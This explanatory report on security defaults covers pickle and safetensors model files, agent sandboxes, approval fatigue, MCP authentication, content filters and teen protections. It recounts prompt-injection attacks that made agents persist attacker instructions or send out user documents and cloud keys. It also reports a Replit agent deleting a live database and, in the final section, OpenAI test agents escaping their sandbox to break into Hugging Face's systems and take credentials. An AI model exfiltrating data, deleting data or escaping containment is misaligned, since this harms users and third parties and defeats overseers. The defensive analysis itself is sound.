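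PyTorch's option makes pickle, a dangerous format, safer to load. Someone has to keep the option on, maintain its list of approved functions and fix it when researchers find a way to bypass it. Safetensors removes the danger from the weights file itself, so it needs no such setting or list. A safetensors reader could still contain a programming error, but there are fewer places for one because it does far less than a pickle reader.

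The protection comes from how little the format can express. Keras stores a model's structure as JSON, a plain-text data format, but Digregorio and colleagues could run code through it because the Keras software turned that text back into working Python objects.

Safetensors has also spread because its files load faster, which one developer told a colleague mattered more than the security precaution. The first PyTorch users to switch mostly did so through a Hugging Face tool that automatically converts a model and sends its owner a proposal to add the new file. Anyone can request a conversion, so many owners received proposals they had not asked for. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) found that 83.5% of these proposals were still open and owners had accepted 13.9%. Some owners worried that the converted model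 would behave differently, and a few reported files that failed to load. Acceptance rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024.

Among roughly 400 older repositories that had adopted safetensors, 98.7% kept their original, unsafe PyTorch files, so a program that requests the old file still gets it. The conversion tool was also vulnerable, because it had to open the old pickle file to convert it. In February 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could use this step to hijack the conversion service.

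Safetensors also leaves out the model's structure. The user's software already contains the code for common designs, but the publisher of an unusual one supplies Python code with the weights, and running it is as risky as running any other program from a stranger. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found such code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs this code only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. Nguyen and colleagues found 48 places where programmers had done so for a flagged model.

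A 2026 PyTorch release lets `torch.load` open safetensors files without a separate library, though PyTorch still labels the feature unstable. Version 2.11 changed the default for `torch.hub.load`, a function that downloads a model together with its code. The function now asks for confirmation before running code from a repository that is not on the user's trusted list, instead of printing a warning and continuing, according to the release notes in PyTorch's *pypi torch 2.11.0*.

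## AI agents whose sandbox is optional

PyTorch's restricted loading limits what a model file can do when someone opens it. AI agents need similar limits on a much wider range of activity, because they choose and run commands on a user's computer. Many agents include a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses the code inside it can reach. In OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent, the sandbox is off until the owner turns it on, while some coding assistants start with theirs on.

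### What an agent can do on a computer

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, programs that do things such as read a file or search the web. The software around the model, called the harness, gives it the user's request and a list of tools. When the model calls a tool, the harness runs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the task is finished. One common tool runs shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, so an agent with this tool can do almost anything its user could do at a keyboard. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines personal agents that also hold the login details for their owners' accounts and can install add-ons, called skills, written by strangers.

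An agent with this much access can do damage by misunderstanding a request, for example by deleting the wrong folder. An attacker can also hide instructions in a web page, email or file, and the model may follow them as if they came from the user. This attack, called prompt injection, is hard to prevent because the model receives the user's words and everything it reads as one stream of text. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, in one benchmark such attacks on the company's Claude Opus 4.7 model succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5 to 6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts.

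The two main protections are approval prompts and sandboxes. With approval prompts, the harness asks the user for permission before an action. A sandbox lets the action go ahead but limits what it can reach. Suppose an agent clearing out temporary files issues a command that would delete the user's photographs. An approval prompt helps only if the user reads and understands the command. If the photographs are outside the sandbox, the command fails even if the user never reads it.

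Many users also give their agent written rules, such as a ban on running commands found in an email. The model often follows these rules, but nothing enforces them, and an attacker who can mislead the model can also get it to ignore them.

### OpenClaw's default

OpenClaw runs on its owner's computer and takes requests through messaging apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. According to OpenClaw's documentation as of July 2026, sandboxing is off by default, so the agent's commands run directly on the owner's computer. The setting has three values:

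- `off`, the default, sandboxes nothing.
- `non-main` sandboxes group chats and other channels, but not the owner's main conversation with the agent.
- `all` sandboxes every conversation.

Turning on the sandbox can require more than changing the setting. The standard method uses Docker, a program that runs other software in isolated containers. The owner must have Docker and first build an image, the template for each container. If the image is missing, the agent's sandboxed tools stop with an error.

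Once the sandbox is on, commands run in a container where, by default, they have no network access, can't change system files and use a separate workspace instead of the agent's real one. The program that receives messages still runs outside the sandbox, and owners can let chosen commands run outside it too. OpenClaw's developers warn that the sandbox is "not a perfect security boundary".

Pirch and colleagues rate OpenClaw's sandboxing as only partly implemented, a label they use for protections that cover only some attacks or need extra configuration. They tested OpenClaw and three similar agents and concluded that running them securely requires detailed knowledge of the system and careful configuration.

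### What the sandbox stops, and how many people use it

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests OpenClaw's protections against an attack the researchers designed, then looks for those protections in public configuration files. In the attack, a message gets an agent to save the attacker's instructions in its own configuration, act on them after a restart and pass them on to other agents. The researchers ran the attack on an isolated network with four language models.

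| Protection | Trials in which the whole attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Written advice to be careful | 55% |
| Also a written rule to treat outside content as information, not instructions | 53% |
| Also a written rule against changing configuration files on request | 37% |
| Restrictions on shell commands | 0% |
| Sandbox | 0% |

Restricting shell commands and sandboxing both stopped the harmful action at the end of the attack. With only shell commands restricted, however, agents still saved the attacker's instructions in 75% of trials and passed them on in 70%, so an attack that needed no shell command could still have worked. The sandbox stopped all three stages because the changed configuration file existed only inside the container and disappeared with it. That result probably depends on the sandbox's settings, since OpenClaw also has an option that lets sandboxed tools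 write to the agent's real workspace, where the configuration file is.

A similar agent, Hermes, scans skills for dangerous code before installing them. The scanner blocked the original versions of the attack every time, but versions the researchers adapted to evade it succeeded in 57% of trials, compared with 91% for the equivalent attack on OpenClaw.

In April 2026 the researchers collected every OpenClaw configuration file they could find through GitHub's public index. They found 104 files, of which 82 were readable and not duplicates.

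| Type of file | Files | Shell commands restricted | Sandbox on | Gateway authentication set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' backups | 36 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Active deployments | 14 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Docker templates | 7 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| All readable files, including other templates | 82 | 3 | 0 | 51 |

Gateway authentication controls who can connect to the agent, but it doesn't stop a harmful message that arrives through a channel the owner has already allowed. Zhang and colleagues take the 29 backups with authentication as evidence that their owners had thought about security but protected the wrong thing. They may be right, but some owners could have copied the setting from a template without thinking about it.

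The survey is weaker evidence about OpenClaw users in general. For the 36 backups, a count of zero gives a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 9.7%, but that assumes the files are a random sample. People who publish their configuration on GitHub may be more careless than other users, or more expert. Only 14 of the files came from active deployments, while the project reported more than 40,000 active installations that month.

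If a file doesn't mention the sandbox, the default setting applied, and the default was off. OpenClaw's own sandbox was therefore probably off, but the owner may have been running the whole agent in a virtual machine or on a spare computer. The researchers may also have missed some sandboxes, because they report checking `tools.sandbox`, whereas OpenClaw's documentation puts the switch under `agents.defaults.sandbox`. The survey is good evidence that few owners turn the sandbox on, but it can't establish that none do.

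The sandbox probably stays off partly because people copy templates that don't turn it on. Zhang and colleagues also examined 393 templates from the two largest community collections of OpenClaw personalities, the text files that tell an agent how to behave. Of these, 216 had no security instructions. Neither collection included a configuration file, so the templates provided written security instructions at best and left the sandbox off.

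The researchers also argue that owners abandon protections that are too much trouble. They found 14 reports on GitHub of problems with OpenClaw's approval system. One user chose "Always Allow" for a harmless command and found that this had also approved the shell, which can run any command. Another reported that a security setting had no effect in one version. A third, who said approvals took 20 to 30 minutes a day, downgraded. These reports show real faults, but only the third describes someone abandoning a protection.

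### How coding assistants start

Coding assistants are agents that write and run software. They usually work inside one project folder, which gives a sandbox a natural boundary and makes it easier to design.

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, when its assistant Codex runs on the user's computer with default settings, it can normally write only inside the project folder, has no network access, and asks for approval to go further. Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, turned its sandbox on for all users in version 1.14. According to Zed's announcement, the agent's commands can't by default write outside the project, use the network or change the folder that holds the project's version history.

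In the editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code), the sandbox is a separate setting. VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* labels it a preview feature on macOS and Linux and experimental on Windows. VS Code's security advice is to turn it on where possible, which suggests that it is normally off. GitHub's Copilot app leaves its local sandbox off unless a company's managed settings require it, according to GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings*.

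Cursor, another code editor, defaults to "Auto-Run in Sandbox", according to a reply in the support-forum thread *Cursor default "Auto-Run Mode" "Command Allowlist" is recklessly dangerous*. This mode runs commands without a prompt as long as they stay inside the sandbox.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviews the security of 21 agent products as of April 2026, including Google's Gemini CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. The table combines the paper's account with the makers' documentation.

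| Product | Before the user changes anything | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Works freely in the project folder and asks before going outside it | On |
| Cursor | Runs commands inside the sandbox without asking | On |
| Zed | Works in the project and asks for extra access when a task needs it | On since version 1.14, where the system supports it |
| Claude Code | Asks before risky actions | Included, with a setting to turn it on or off |
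| Gemini CLI | Starts in a restricted mode that asks before actions | Available through macOS or a container |
| VS Code | Runs common read-only commands and asks about risky ones | Separate switch |

A sandbox that is turned on may allow more in one product than in another. Codex and Zed block network access by default. VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* warns that turning on its sandbox does not block outgoing connections. A command that the agent runs because of hidden instructions could therefore still send out any files it can read, unless the user also restricts the network.

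Wang and colleagues sort products by what each allows before anyone configures it. An open default allows everything, as in Aider, a coding assistant with no sandbox. A partial default, as in Claude Code and Cursor, allows common actions and holds back dangerous ones. A closed default, as in Codex and Gemini CLI, denies actions until the user permits them. A tiered default varies by layer, as in OpenClaw.

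This classification combines the two kinds of protection. Codex counts as closed because of its sandbox, and Gemini CLI because it asks permission, though a tired user can undo a permission prompt's protection much more easily than a sandbox's. The tiered label for OpenClaw is also generous, because Zhang and colleagues found that by default it runs whatever tools the model calls, with no second check.

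*Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Wei, 2026) examined the code and technical documents of 70 agent projects to see what kind of isolation they contained.

| Strongest description of the isolation | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| Separate processes | 45% |
| Containers | 31% |
| WebAssembly, which gives code only the abilities it has been granted | 7% |

Wei's figures cover features that ship with the software, whether or not they are switched on. OpenClaw can run commands in a container, but an ordinary installation doesn't. Separate processes also provide weak isolation, because a command in its own process can usually still open any file that its user can.

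Users can turn off a sandbox even when it is on by default. In Codex, the option `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, or `--yolo` for short, removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts. Employers can block this option through managed settings. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* includes the company's own settings, which allow Codex to run only in its two sandboxed modes.

### When the boundary is in the wrong place

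The user who started the Cursor thread had opened the computer's root folder, which contains every other folder, as the project. Cursor's sandbox was on, but it limited the agent to a project that covered the entire computer. The reply acknowledged that "confined to workspace" means little in that case.

Replit, a service for building software with an AI agent, had a more serious incident in July 2025, when its agent deleted a live database. Wang and colleagues trace the deletion to an overly broad sandbox configuration that let the agent change live data during development work. Blocking the agent's access to the live database would have prevented the deletion, even if the agent had made the same mistake.

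They also attribute every public incident in their review, including this one, to open defaults. That is hard to accept because two of their examples of an open default, Copilot CLI's "YOLO" mode and Cursor's Auto-Run, are modes rather than the settings every user starts with. They use the Replit case to illustrate a different cause as well, permissions that grow gradually as users keep approving more.

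Zed's sandbox covers the tools that run commands and fetch web pages, but not the tool that edits files. A misled agent could therefore add harmful code to the project, and that code would run outside the sandbox when the user later started the program. Zed's documentation lists other parts of the editor that the sandbox doesn't cover, including the ordinary terminal and the language servers that analyse code.

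Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, had a different kind of gap. The agent runs code in a virtual machine that could connect only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service. Someone outside the company showed that a file with hidden instructions could make Claude upload the user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The filter allowed the upload because it went to an approved address. Anthropic now also checks that each request carries the login token issued for that session.

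### Approval fatigue

Approval prompts can give strong protection without a sandbox, but this depends on people examining every request carefully. Claude Code originally relied on these prompts. It could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Users approved about 93% of the requests, according to Anthropic's usage data, and the company reports that people paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them.

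Most of a coding assistant's requests are harmless, so the 93% alone doesn't prove that people had stopped reading. To measure attention, a researcher would have to plant harmful requests among the ordinary ones and count how often users approved them. Still, people are unlikely to read so many prompts carefully. Wang and colleagues estimate that a single job, such as reorganising a program's login code, can produce dozens.

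Most ways to reduce the number of prompts weaken the protection. "Always allow" stops repeated prompts for a command but leaves the permission in place for later, when the same command might do harm. Wang and colleagues found that permissions in most products could grow during a session but not shrink. Anthropic's experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users. They also interrupted the agent more often, so some had switched from checking each step to watching the work as a whole. That takes skill and becomes harder when several agents work at once.

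Claude Code, Codex and VS Code can instead have a second AI model check the requests. Anthropic reports that its checker catches about 83% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted, so about one in six gets through.

Actions inside a sandbox can run without approval, so the user sees fewer prompts and the agent can't reach anything more than before. Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%, which could let users give each remaining prompt more thought. The benefit depends on the mode, since Anthropic's documentation describes one in which sandboxed commands run automatically and another in which they still go through the usual approvals.

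Most of the safeguards in earlier sections inconvenience their users, for example by adding a second login step or preventing a model file from opening. A sandbox that fits the work can make an agent less tiresome to use, which is a strong argument for turning it on by default.

A sandbox also protects people who approve something they shouldn't. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher, testing the company's defences, tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with an instruction to send the colleague's cloud-service login keys to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repeated runs. Because the instruction came from the user, a filter looking for departures from the user's wishes had none to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's surroundings, such as blocking the outgoing connection or keeping the keys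 out of reach, would have stopped the attack.

### The case for leaving the sandbox off

A sandbox breaks some tools. OpenClaw's container has no network access, so an agent inside it can't install new software. Its standard image also leaves out Node, a program that some skills need. A project folder is a suitable boundary for a coding assistant, but a personal agent can't organise files across a whole computer if it can access only a separate workspace.

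Isolation can also make a product less reliable. Anthropic first ran all of Claude Cowork inside a virtual machine, and the product became unusable whenever the machine failed to start. The company then moved the agent's main loop out of the virtual machine and left only code execution inside, so that Claude could still respond and help with the fault. Corporate customers also complained that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

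Sandbox support also depends on the user's system, so a maker that required a sandbox everywhere would shut out some users. On Linux, Zed's sandbox needs a separate program called Bubblewrap. On Windows, it works only through WSL, Microsoft's system for running Linux programs. GitHub's *Using local sandboxing* lists the Windows 11 versions and updates that its sandbox requires. Codex's Linux sandbox may not work inside a Docker container. When it doesn't, OpenAI advises users to rely on the container and turn the inner sandbox off.

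These are good reasons to let people turn a sandbox off, and to leave it off where it doesn't work, but not to leave it off for everyone. Zed had the same platform problems and still turned its sandbox on wherever the system supported it. When a task needs more access, Zed's agent can request it but must give a reason.

The sandbox is harder to turn on by default in OpenClaw, because it needs Docker and owners want the agent to do more. OpenClaw's `non-main` setting is a compromise that leaves the owner's conversation unrestricted but runs group chats, where strangers can send messages, in the sandbox. OpenClaw could make this the default on computers that have Docker, or require new owners to choose during installation. Zhang and colleagues go further and recommend that agents ship with the sandbox on and let owners opt out.

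### Optional authentication in the Model Context Protocol

A sandbox limits what an agent can do on the computer where it runs. Agents also connect to outside tools, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Most of the MCP servers in the scan described earlier did not check who was connecting.

In *From TCP/IP to MCP*, Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026) describe how that check was added late and remained optional. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. The March 2025 version of the specification introduced authorisation, which controls who may use a restricted server, as an optional feature. By February 2026 there were more than 70,000 potential MCP servers.

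Many developers who did add authorisation got it wrong. The first design relied on programs registering themselves with a server, which developers often lacked the expertise to implement correctly. In a study cited by Bucknall and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues tested remote servers with authorisation and found a flaw in this method in 96.6% of them. The November 2025 specification moved to a different method but kept the old one as a fallback so that existing software would still work.

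In April 2026 the company OX Security reported that MCP's official development kits start local servers by running whatever command is in a configuration file, without checking it, so an attacker who could change the file could run code. One proposed fix would have allowed only verified servers to start, but it would have stopped every existing local server from launching until its developer updated it. Anthropic replied that MCP is designed for trusted configuration files, so this was not a vulnerability in the protocol, and that application developers should add their own safeguards. Snowflake had similarly argued that its customers were responsible for their own logins.

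The web went through a longer version of this. HTTPS became a standard in 2000, yet in 2017 half of the most popular websites still used unencrypted HTTP by default. Website owners had to buy a certificate and go through a difficult installation, and they lost little by not bothering. Bucknall and colleagues credit three changes with making HTTPS widespread:

- Let's Encrypt made certificates cheap and easy to obtain.
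- Browsers began to warn people about insecure sites.
- The US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016.

They suggest equivalents for MCP. Free tools could check and certify servers, the official development kits could warn users when an agent connects to an unverified server, and large companies or government agencies could refuse to use unverified servers for critical work.

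The three changes to the web overlapped, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed, but the first probably made the others workable. A browser warning is little use to a small website that can't afford a certificate. By the same reasoning, MCP first needs a form of authorisation that ordinary developers can set up correctly, and the 96.6% failure rate shows that the original method fell far short of this. The standard command for creating a server could then include it automatically, which would also protect developers who never read the specification.

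Bucknall and colleagues caution that they have not measured how insecure MCP is overall, and that some problems with agents have no robust technical solution yet. Authorisation keeps strangers from using a server, but it doesn't stop an approved server from returning text with hidden instructions. HTTPS has a similar limit, since it also encrypts connections to fraudulent websites.

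## Content filters and parental controls in AI products

A content filter limits what people can get an AI model to write. The developer usually decides whether an app's filter is on, and a parent may decide for a teenager's account. Developers and parents have both had to find and turn on protections that AI companies had already built.

### Refusals and filters

Companies train their language models to decline some requests, such as requests for help making a bomb. These refusals are built into the model wherever it runs. A filter is separate from the model and is usually a classifier, a second model that labels inputs or outputs as allowed or harmful so that other software can block or flag the harmful ones. A developer who connects an app to a model through an API gets the trained refusals but may not get a filter.

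A filter can stop harmful requests that get past the model's training. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and a filter catches 80% of the rest. The share that gets a harmful answer then falls from 5% to 1%. The gain is smaller if wording that gets past the model also gets past the filter.

### What five services turn on

The table compares five services that developers use to access AI models, based on the companies' own documentation. It leaves out trained refusals, which vary from model to model.

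| Service | On with no configuration | What customers can change | What always stays on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini API | Built-in protections against severe harms | Filters for five kinds of content, all off by default on recent models | The built-in protections |
| Mistral's API | No separate filter | Filters that the developer adds to a request or an agent | Nothing that Mistral's guides to these features mention |
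| Microsoft's Azure OpenAI | Filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and detection of attempts to get around the rules | Thresholds for everyone; switching the main filters off only with Microsoft's approval | Nothing, for customers with that approval |
| Amazon Bedrock | Detection of abuse, including images of child sexual abuse | "Guardrails" that the customer creates and pays for | Detection of child sexual abuse images, for which Amazon describes no opt-out |
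| OpenAI's API | Checks for dangerous requests, mainly in biology and chemistry | Moderation scores that the developer requests | The checks, unless OpenAI grants special access |

Of the five, Microsoft turns on the most filtering by default. It blocks both prompts and answers that reach medium severity in any of the four main categories. Customers can weaken this considerably without approval by choosing to block only high-severity content. They could also do so by accident, because Microsoft reverses the labels in a table of settings. It labels High "most restrictive" and Low "least restrictive", although High flags the least content and Low the most.

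Customers can also give an agent its own set of filters, which completely replaces the model's. If the new set covers only what users type and what the agent answers, harmful text can pass between the agent and its tools unchecked.

Google offers similar filters but leaves them off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Google's *Safety settings* attributes this to "the model's inherent safety". For every category, an earlier default blocked content with a medium or high probability of being unsafe. Google's built-in protections are separate from these filters and cover harms including child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, according to its *Understand and configure safety settings*.

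When a developer turns on Google's filters, they block content based on how likely it is to be unsafe, rather than how severe it is. In Google's example, a filter might give "The robot punched me" a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", even though many people would consider the second sentence more severe.

Microsoft has moved in the opposite direction on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. Its *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service* listed jailbreak detection as off by default, but a later version, *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*, lists it as on. The two companies may differ partly because Google sets defaults for models it trains itself, while Microsoft also sells other companies' models and has less control over what they refuse. Microsoft's default filters don't apply to the speech-recognition model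 Whisper, and Microsoft warns that filtering isn't available for certain other types of model in its catalogue.

The other three services leave more of the work to developers. On Amazon Bedrock, which offers models from many companies, a developer creates a guardrail and chooses what it should block. Amazon Web Services (AWS) charges for each type of check in the guardrail, according to *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. The developer then has to name the guardrail when calling a model, so a company can have a well-designed guardrail in its account while one of its apps calls the model without it. In April 2026, AWS let administrators close that gap by applying one guardrail to every model call across an organisation (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards*, 2026). Snowflake's customers gained similar control over two-step login only after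 the 2024 thefts.

Mistral, a French AI company, offered developers an optional setting called `safe_prompt`, which put a short instruction before the user's messages, beginning "Always assist with care, respect, and truth." According to Mistral's *Safe Prompt*, models with this instruction declined every question in a set of harmful prompts. The setting only worked if the model followed the instruction, and Mistral now recommends filters instead. Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing* explains that these filters block a harmful request before it reaches the model but don't check the answer. Developers who want to check answers have to send them to a separate moderation service. Developers who use the filters also have to decide whether requests should go through when a filter breaks down.

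OpenAI's moderation service is free, and its *Safety best practices* encourages developers to use it, but developers have to request it. Even then, the model answers as usual, and OpenAI advises developers to treat the moderation scores as signals, "not as an automatic blocking decision". An app that requests the scores but ignores them blocks nothing. Many apps also show an answer word by word as the model writes it, but the scores arrive only once the answer is complete, so users may see harmful text before the app can block it.

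OpenAI runs some checks that developers don't have to request. Since GPT-5, it has sorted API requests by risk. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, it gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. Life-science researchers can apply for a less restricted version.

### One model in two products

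Microsoft says Azure customers get "the same models as OpenAI". Suppose two companies build storytelling apps on the same GPT model, one through Azure and the other directly through OpenAI, and neither changes any settings. In each app, a user asks for a battle scene, and the model writes one violent enough to reach Azure's medium threshold.

Azure blocks the scene and returns an error. OpenAI's API delivers it, and the app receives no warning because the developer never requested moderation scores. Both apps have the model's trained refusals, so testing only those refusals would not reveal the difference.

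### ChatGPT's parental controls and teen version

ChatGPT's protections for teenagers originally depended heavily on families. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) announced the first controls on 29 September. A parent could invite a teenager aged 13 or over to link their accounts. Linking turned on extra protection against graphic content and viral challenges, and let the parent change features and set limits. The technology site Thurrott reported that parents couldn't read the conversations but would get an alert if OpenAI's system detected "acute distress". The teenager could unlink at any time, although OpenAI would tell the parent.

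A parent therefore had to know about the controls, and the teenager had to accept them. By January 2026, teenagers who gave their real age when signing up received some protections automatically, but those who claimed to be adults could avoid them. On 20 January, OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) introduced a system that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system uses signals such as the general topics the user discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and the age of the account. It can overrule the date of birth the user gave.

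OpenAI went further on 18 August with a separate teen version, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). It applies automatically to anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18. The teen version reduces graphic violence, sexual or violent roleplay, and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. It also encourages students to work through their schoolwork instead of just giving them answers, as Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports.

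Some protections, including the alerts, still require a parent to link accounts. OpenAI expanded the alerts in July 2026 to cover cases such as a ban on the teenager's account for violent activity. Age prediction covers only ChatGPT, so a teenager who uses another company's chatbot built on OpenAI's API gets whatever protections that company has chosen.

### How few parents turn controls on

Social media companies have offered parental controls for longer than AI companies, and the known figures for their use are low. Evan Spiegel, Snap's chief executive, told a US Senate hearing in January 2024 that about 20 million American teenagers used Snapchat and that about 400,000 teenagers had linked their accounts to a parent's through its Family Center. If all the linked accounts were American, the controls covered about 2% of Snapchat's American teenage users.

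Instagram's figure was somewhat higher. The Washington Post reported the same month, citing people familiar with the matter, that fewer than 10% of Instagram's teenage users had parental supervision turned on at the end of 2022, and that only a single-digit percentage of the parents who used it had changed any of their child's settings.

In September 2024 Instagram began moving teenagers into "Teen Accounts", which are private by default and limit who can message them and how much sensitive content they see. In April 2025 its owner, Meta, reported that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 had kept these restrictions.

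The contrast between under 10% and 97% overstates the effect of the default. Parental supervision lets a parent oversee an account, while Teen Accounts restrict the account whether or not a parent is involved. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to relax the restrictions, so many may have kept them because they had little choice. Meta's 97% figure also leaves out teenagers whom Instagram mistook for adults. But even if Instagram had mistaken a third of 13- to 15-year-olds for adults, the restrictions would have covered about 65% of the age group (two-thirds of 97%).

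### When teen protections are on but fail

In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. The institute, part of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after its teen version launched. Some protections held up, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay, but others failed, and some were worse in the new version.

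The parental alerts also failed. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, and received no alerts. OpenAI designed the alerts to be narrow, so that fiction or general anger wouldn't set them off, but they are meant to catch a teenager describing suicidal thoughts. The test can't show how often alerts fail for real teenagers, whose accounts have longer histories. The result is still serious because a parent who has linked the accounts may take the absence of an alert as a sign that all is well. Boeing's pilots could have made the same mistake when their display showed no sensor warning.

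In *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* (Bonifacic, 2026), published three days after the launch, some experts argued that OpenAI first had to prove it could be trusted.

### Lockdown Mode, where opt-in may be reasonable

Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting that makes it harder for attackers to steal private information through prompt injection. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI describes it as "not necessary for most users".

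When the setting is on, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so no live request can carry a user's data to an attacker's site. The setting also limits or turns off Deep Research, Agent Mode, file downloads and live connections to other apps. It should work well against the attacks it covers because it removes the features an attacker would need, rather than relying on a classifier to recognise each attack. But many of those features are also what make ChatGPT useful.

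Opt-in is easier to defend for Lockdown Mode than for a teenager's content filter, because everyone would lose features if Lockdown Mode were on by default. Its intended users, such as executives and security teams, are more likely than most to know about the setting, and their administrators can turn it on for them. Someone who chooses Lockdown Mode wants the protection and has no reason to get around it, whereas a teenager may want to escape a content filter. People who leave Lockdown Mode off still have OpenAI's other defences, including sandboxing and monitoring.

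The argument is weaker for untargeted prompt injection. An attacker who hides instructions on a popular web page can reach any user whose ChatGPT reads it. A bookkeeper at a small firm who connects ChatGPT to the company's email may have a lot to lose and never have heard of Lockdown Mode. OpenAI's description could also persuade such a user that they don't need it. OpenAI already puts an "Elevated Risk" label on some features that connect to the network. It could also offer Lockdown Mode whenever someone connects a sensitive account. The setting would remain optional, but users would be asked to choose, and being asked made a large difference in retirement plans.

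### The case against filters on by default

Filters block harmless content as well as harmful content, which most affects people who work with disturbing material. A filter can't easily distinguish a threat from a police officer's request to summarise one. AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* gives the examples of police analysts reading threats, healthcare providers processing notes about patients in crisis, and moderators reviewing users' reports.

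In December 2025 a developer complained on a Microsoft forum that Azure's default filter was blocking legitimate phone numbers. The reply suggested trying a custom filter and, if that failed, applying for permission to change the default one.

Harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones, so even a low error rate can affect many people. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. The model refuses 950 of those, and a filter catches 40 of the remaining 50. If the filter also wrongly blocks 1% of the 999,000 harmless requests, it stops nearly 10,000 of them, or about 250 for each harmful answer it prevents.

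That could be worthwhile if the harmful answers would help someone build a weapon, but it is hardly worthwhile if they contain insults. This is a good reason to treat severe and mild harms differently, as Google does. Its built-in protections against the worst harms are always on, while a developer writing dialogue for a violent video game can decide how much violence to allow. For milder harms, a default that developers can change still gives most of the benefit to those who never look at the settings. Microsoft's approach is more work for developers because they need approval to turn the main filters off, but it makes it harder for a careless or malicious developer to remove them.

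Better training can also reduce the conflict between safety and usefulness. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much help as it safely can instead of simply accepting or refusing a request. In the company's own comparisons, models trained this way were safer and more helpful than models trained to refuse. This training may leave less for a separate filter to block, though the filter can still block a good answer.

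Age-based protections raise a different problem, because the company first has to work out who is a child and will inevitably make mistakes. If 100,000 of a million users are teenagers, a system that identifies 90% of them and misjudges 5% of adults will restrict 90,000 teenagers and 45,000 adults, and miss 10,000 teenagers. Some adults already find ChatGPT's rules too strict, and IT Brief UK described OpenAI's plan for an opt-in "adult mode" aimed partly at writers and other users who had complained.

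An adult whom OpenAI has wrongly moved to the teen version of ChatGPT can keep using it or prove their age through Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. It deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. This limits the privacy risk, but the user still has to trust Persona with their selfie or identity document. Adults who object to OpenAI estimating their age from how they use ChatGPT must also choose between accepting the estimates and verifying their age, which stops them. Verification isn't available on every account.

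Safety checks on APIs can also reduce privacy. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon keeps all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 models for up to 30 days so that automated systems can look for abuse, and its staff may review what those systems flag. Some eligible customers have an exemption until the end of 2026. A hospital or law firm may worry more about that record of confidential conversations than about an occasional blocked answer.

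## AI laboratories that tested models without their production safeguards

AI companies often turn off their products' filters and checks when testing the underlying models, to learn what the models can do without them. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing this way broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Anthropic then searched its test records and found that its Claude models had also broken into real organisations' systems.

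### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit a weakness in software. Each agent had its own task and worked in a sandbox without direct internet access. Agents began escaping the test environment on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems. In a technical report published that August, OpenAI wrote that the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes, taken login credentials and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

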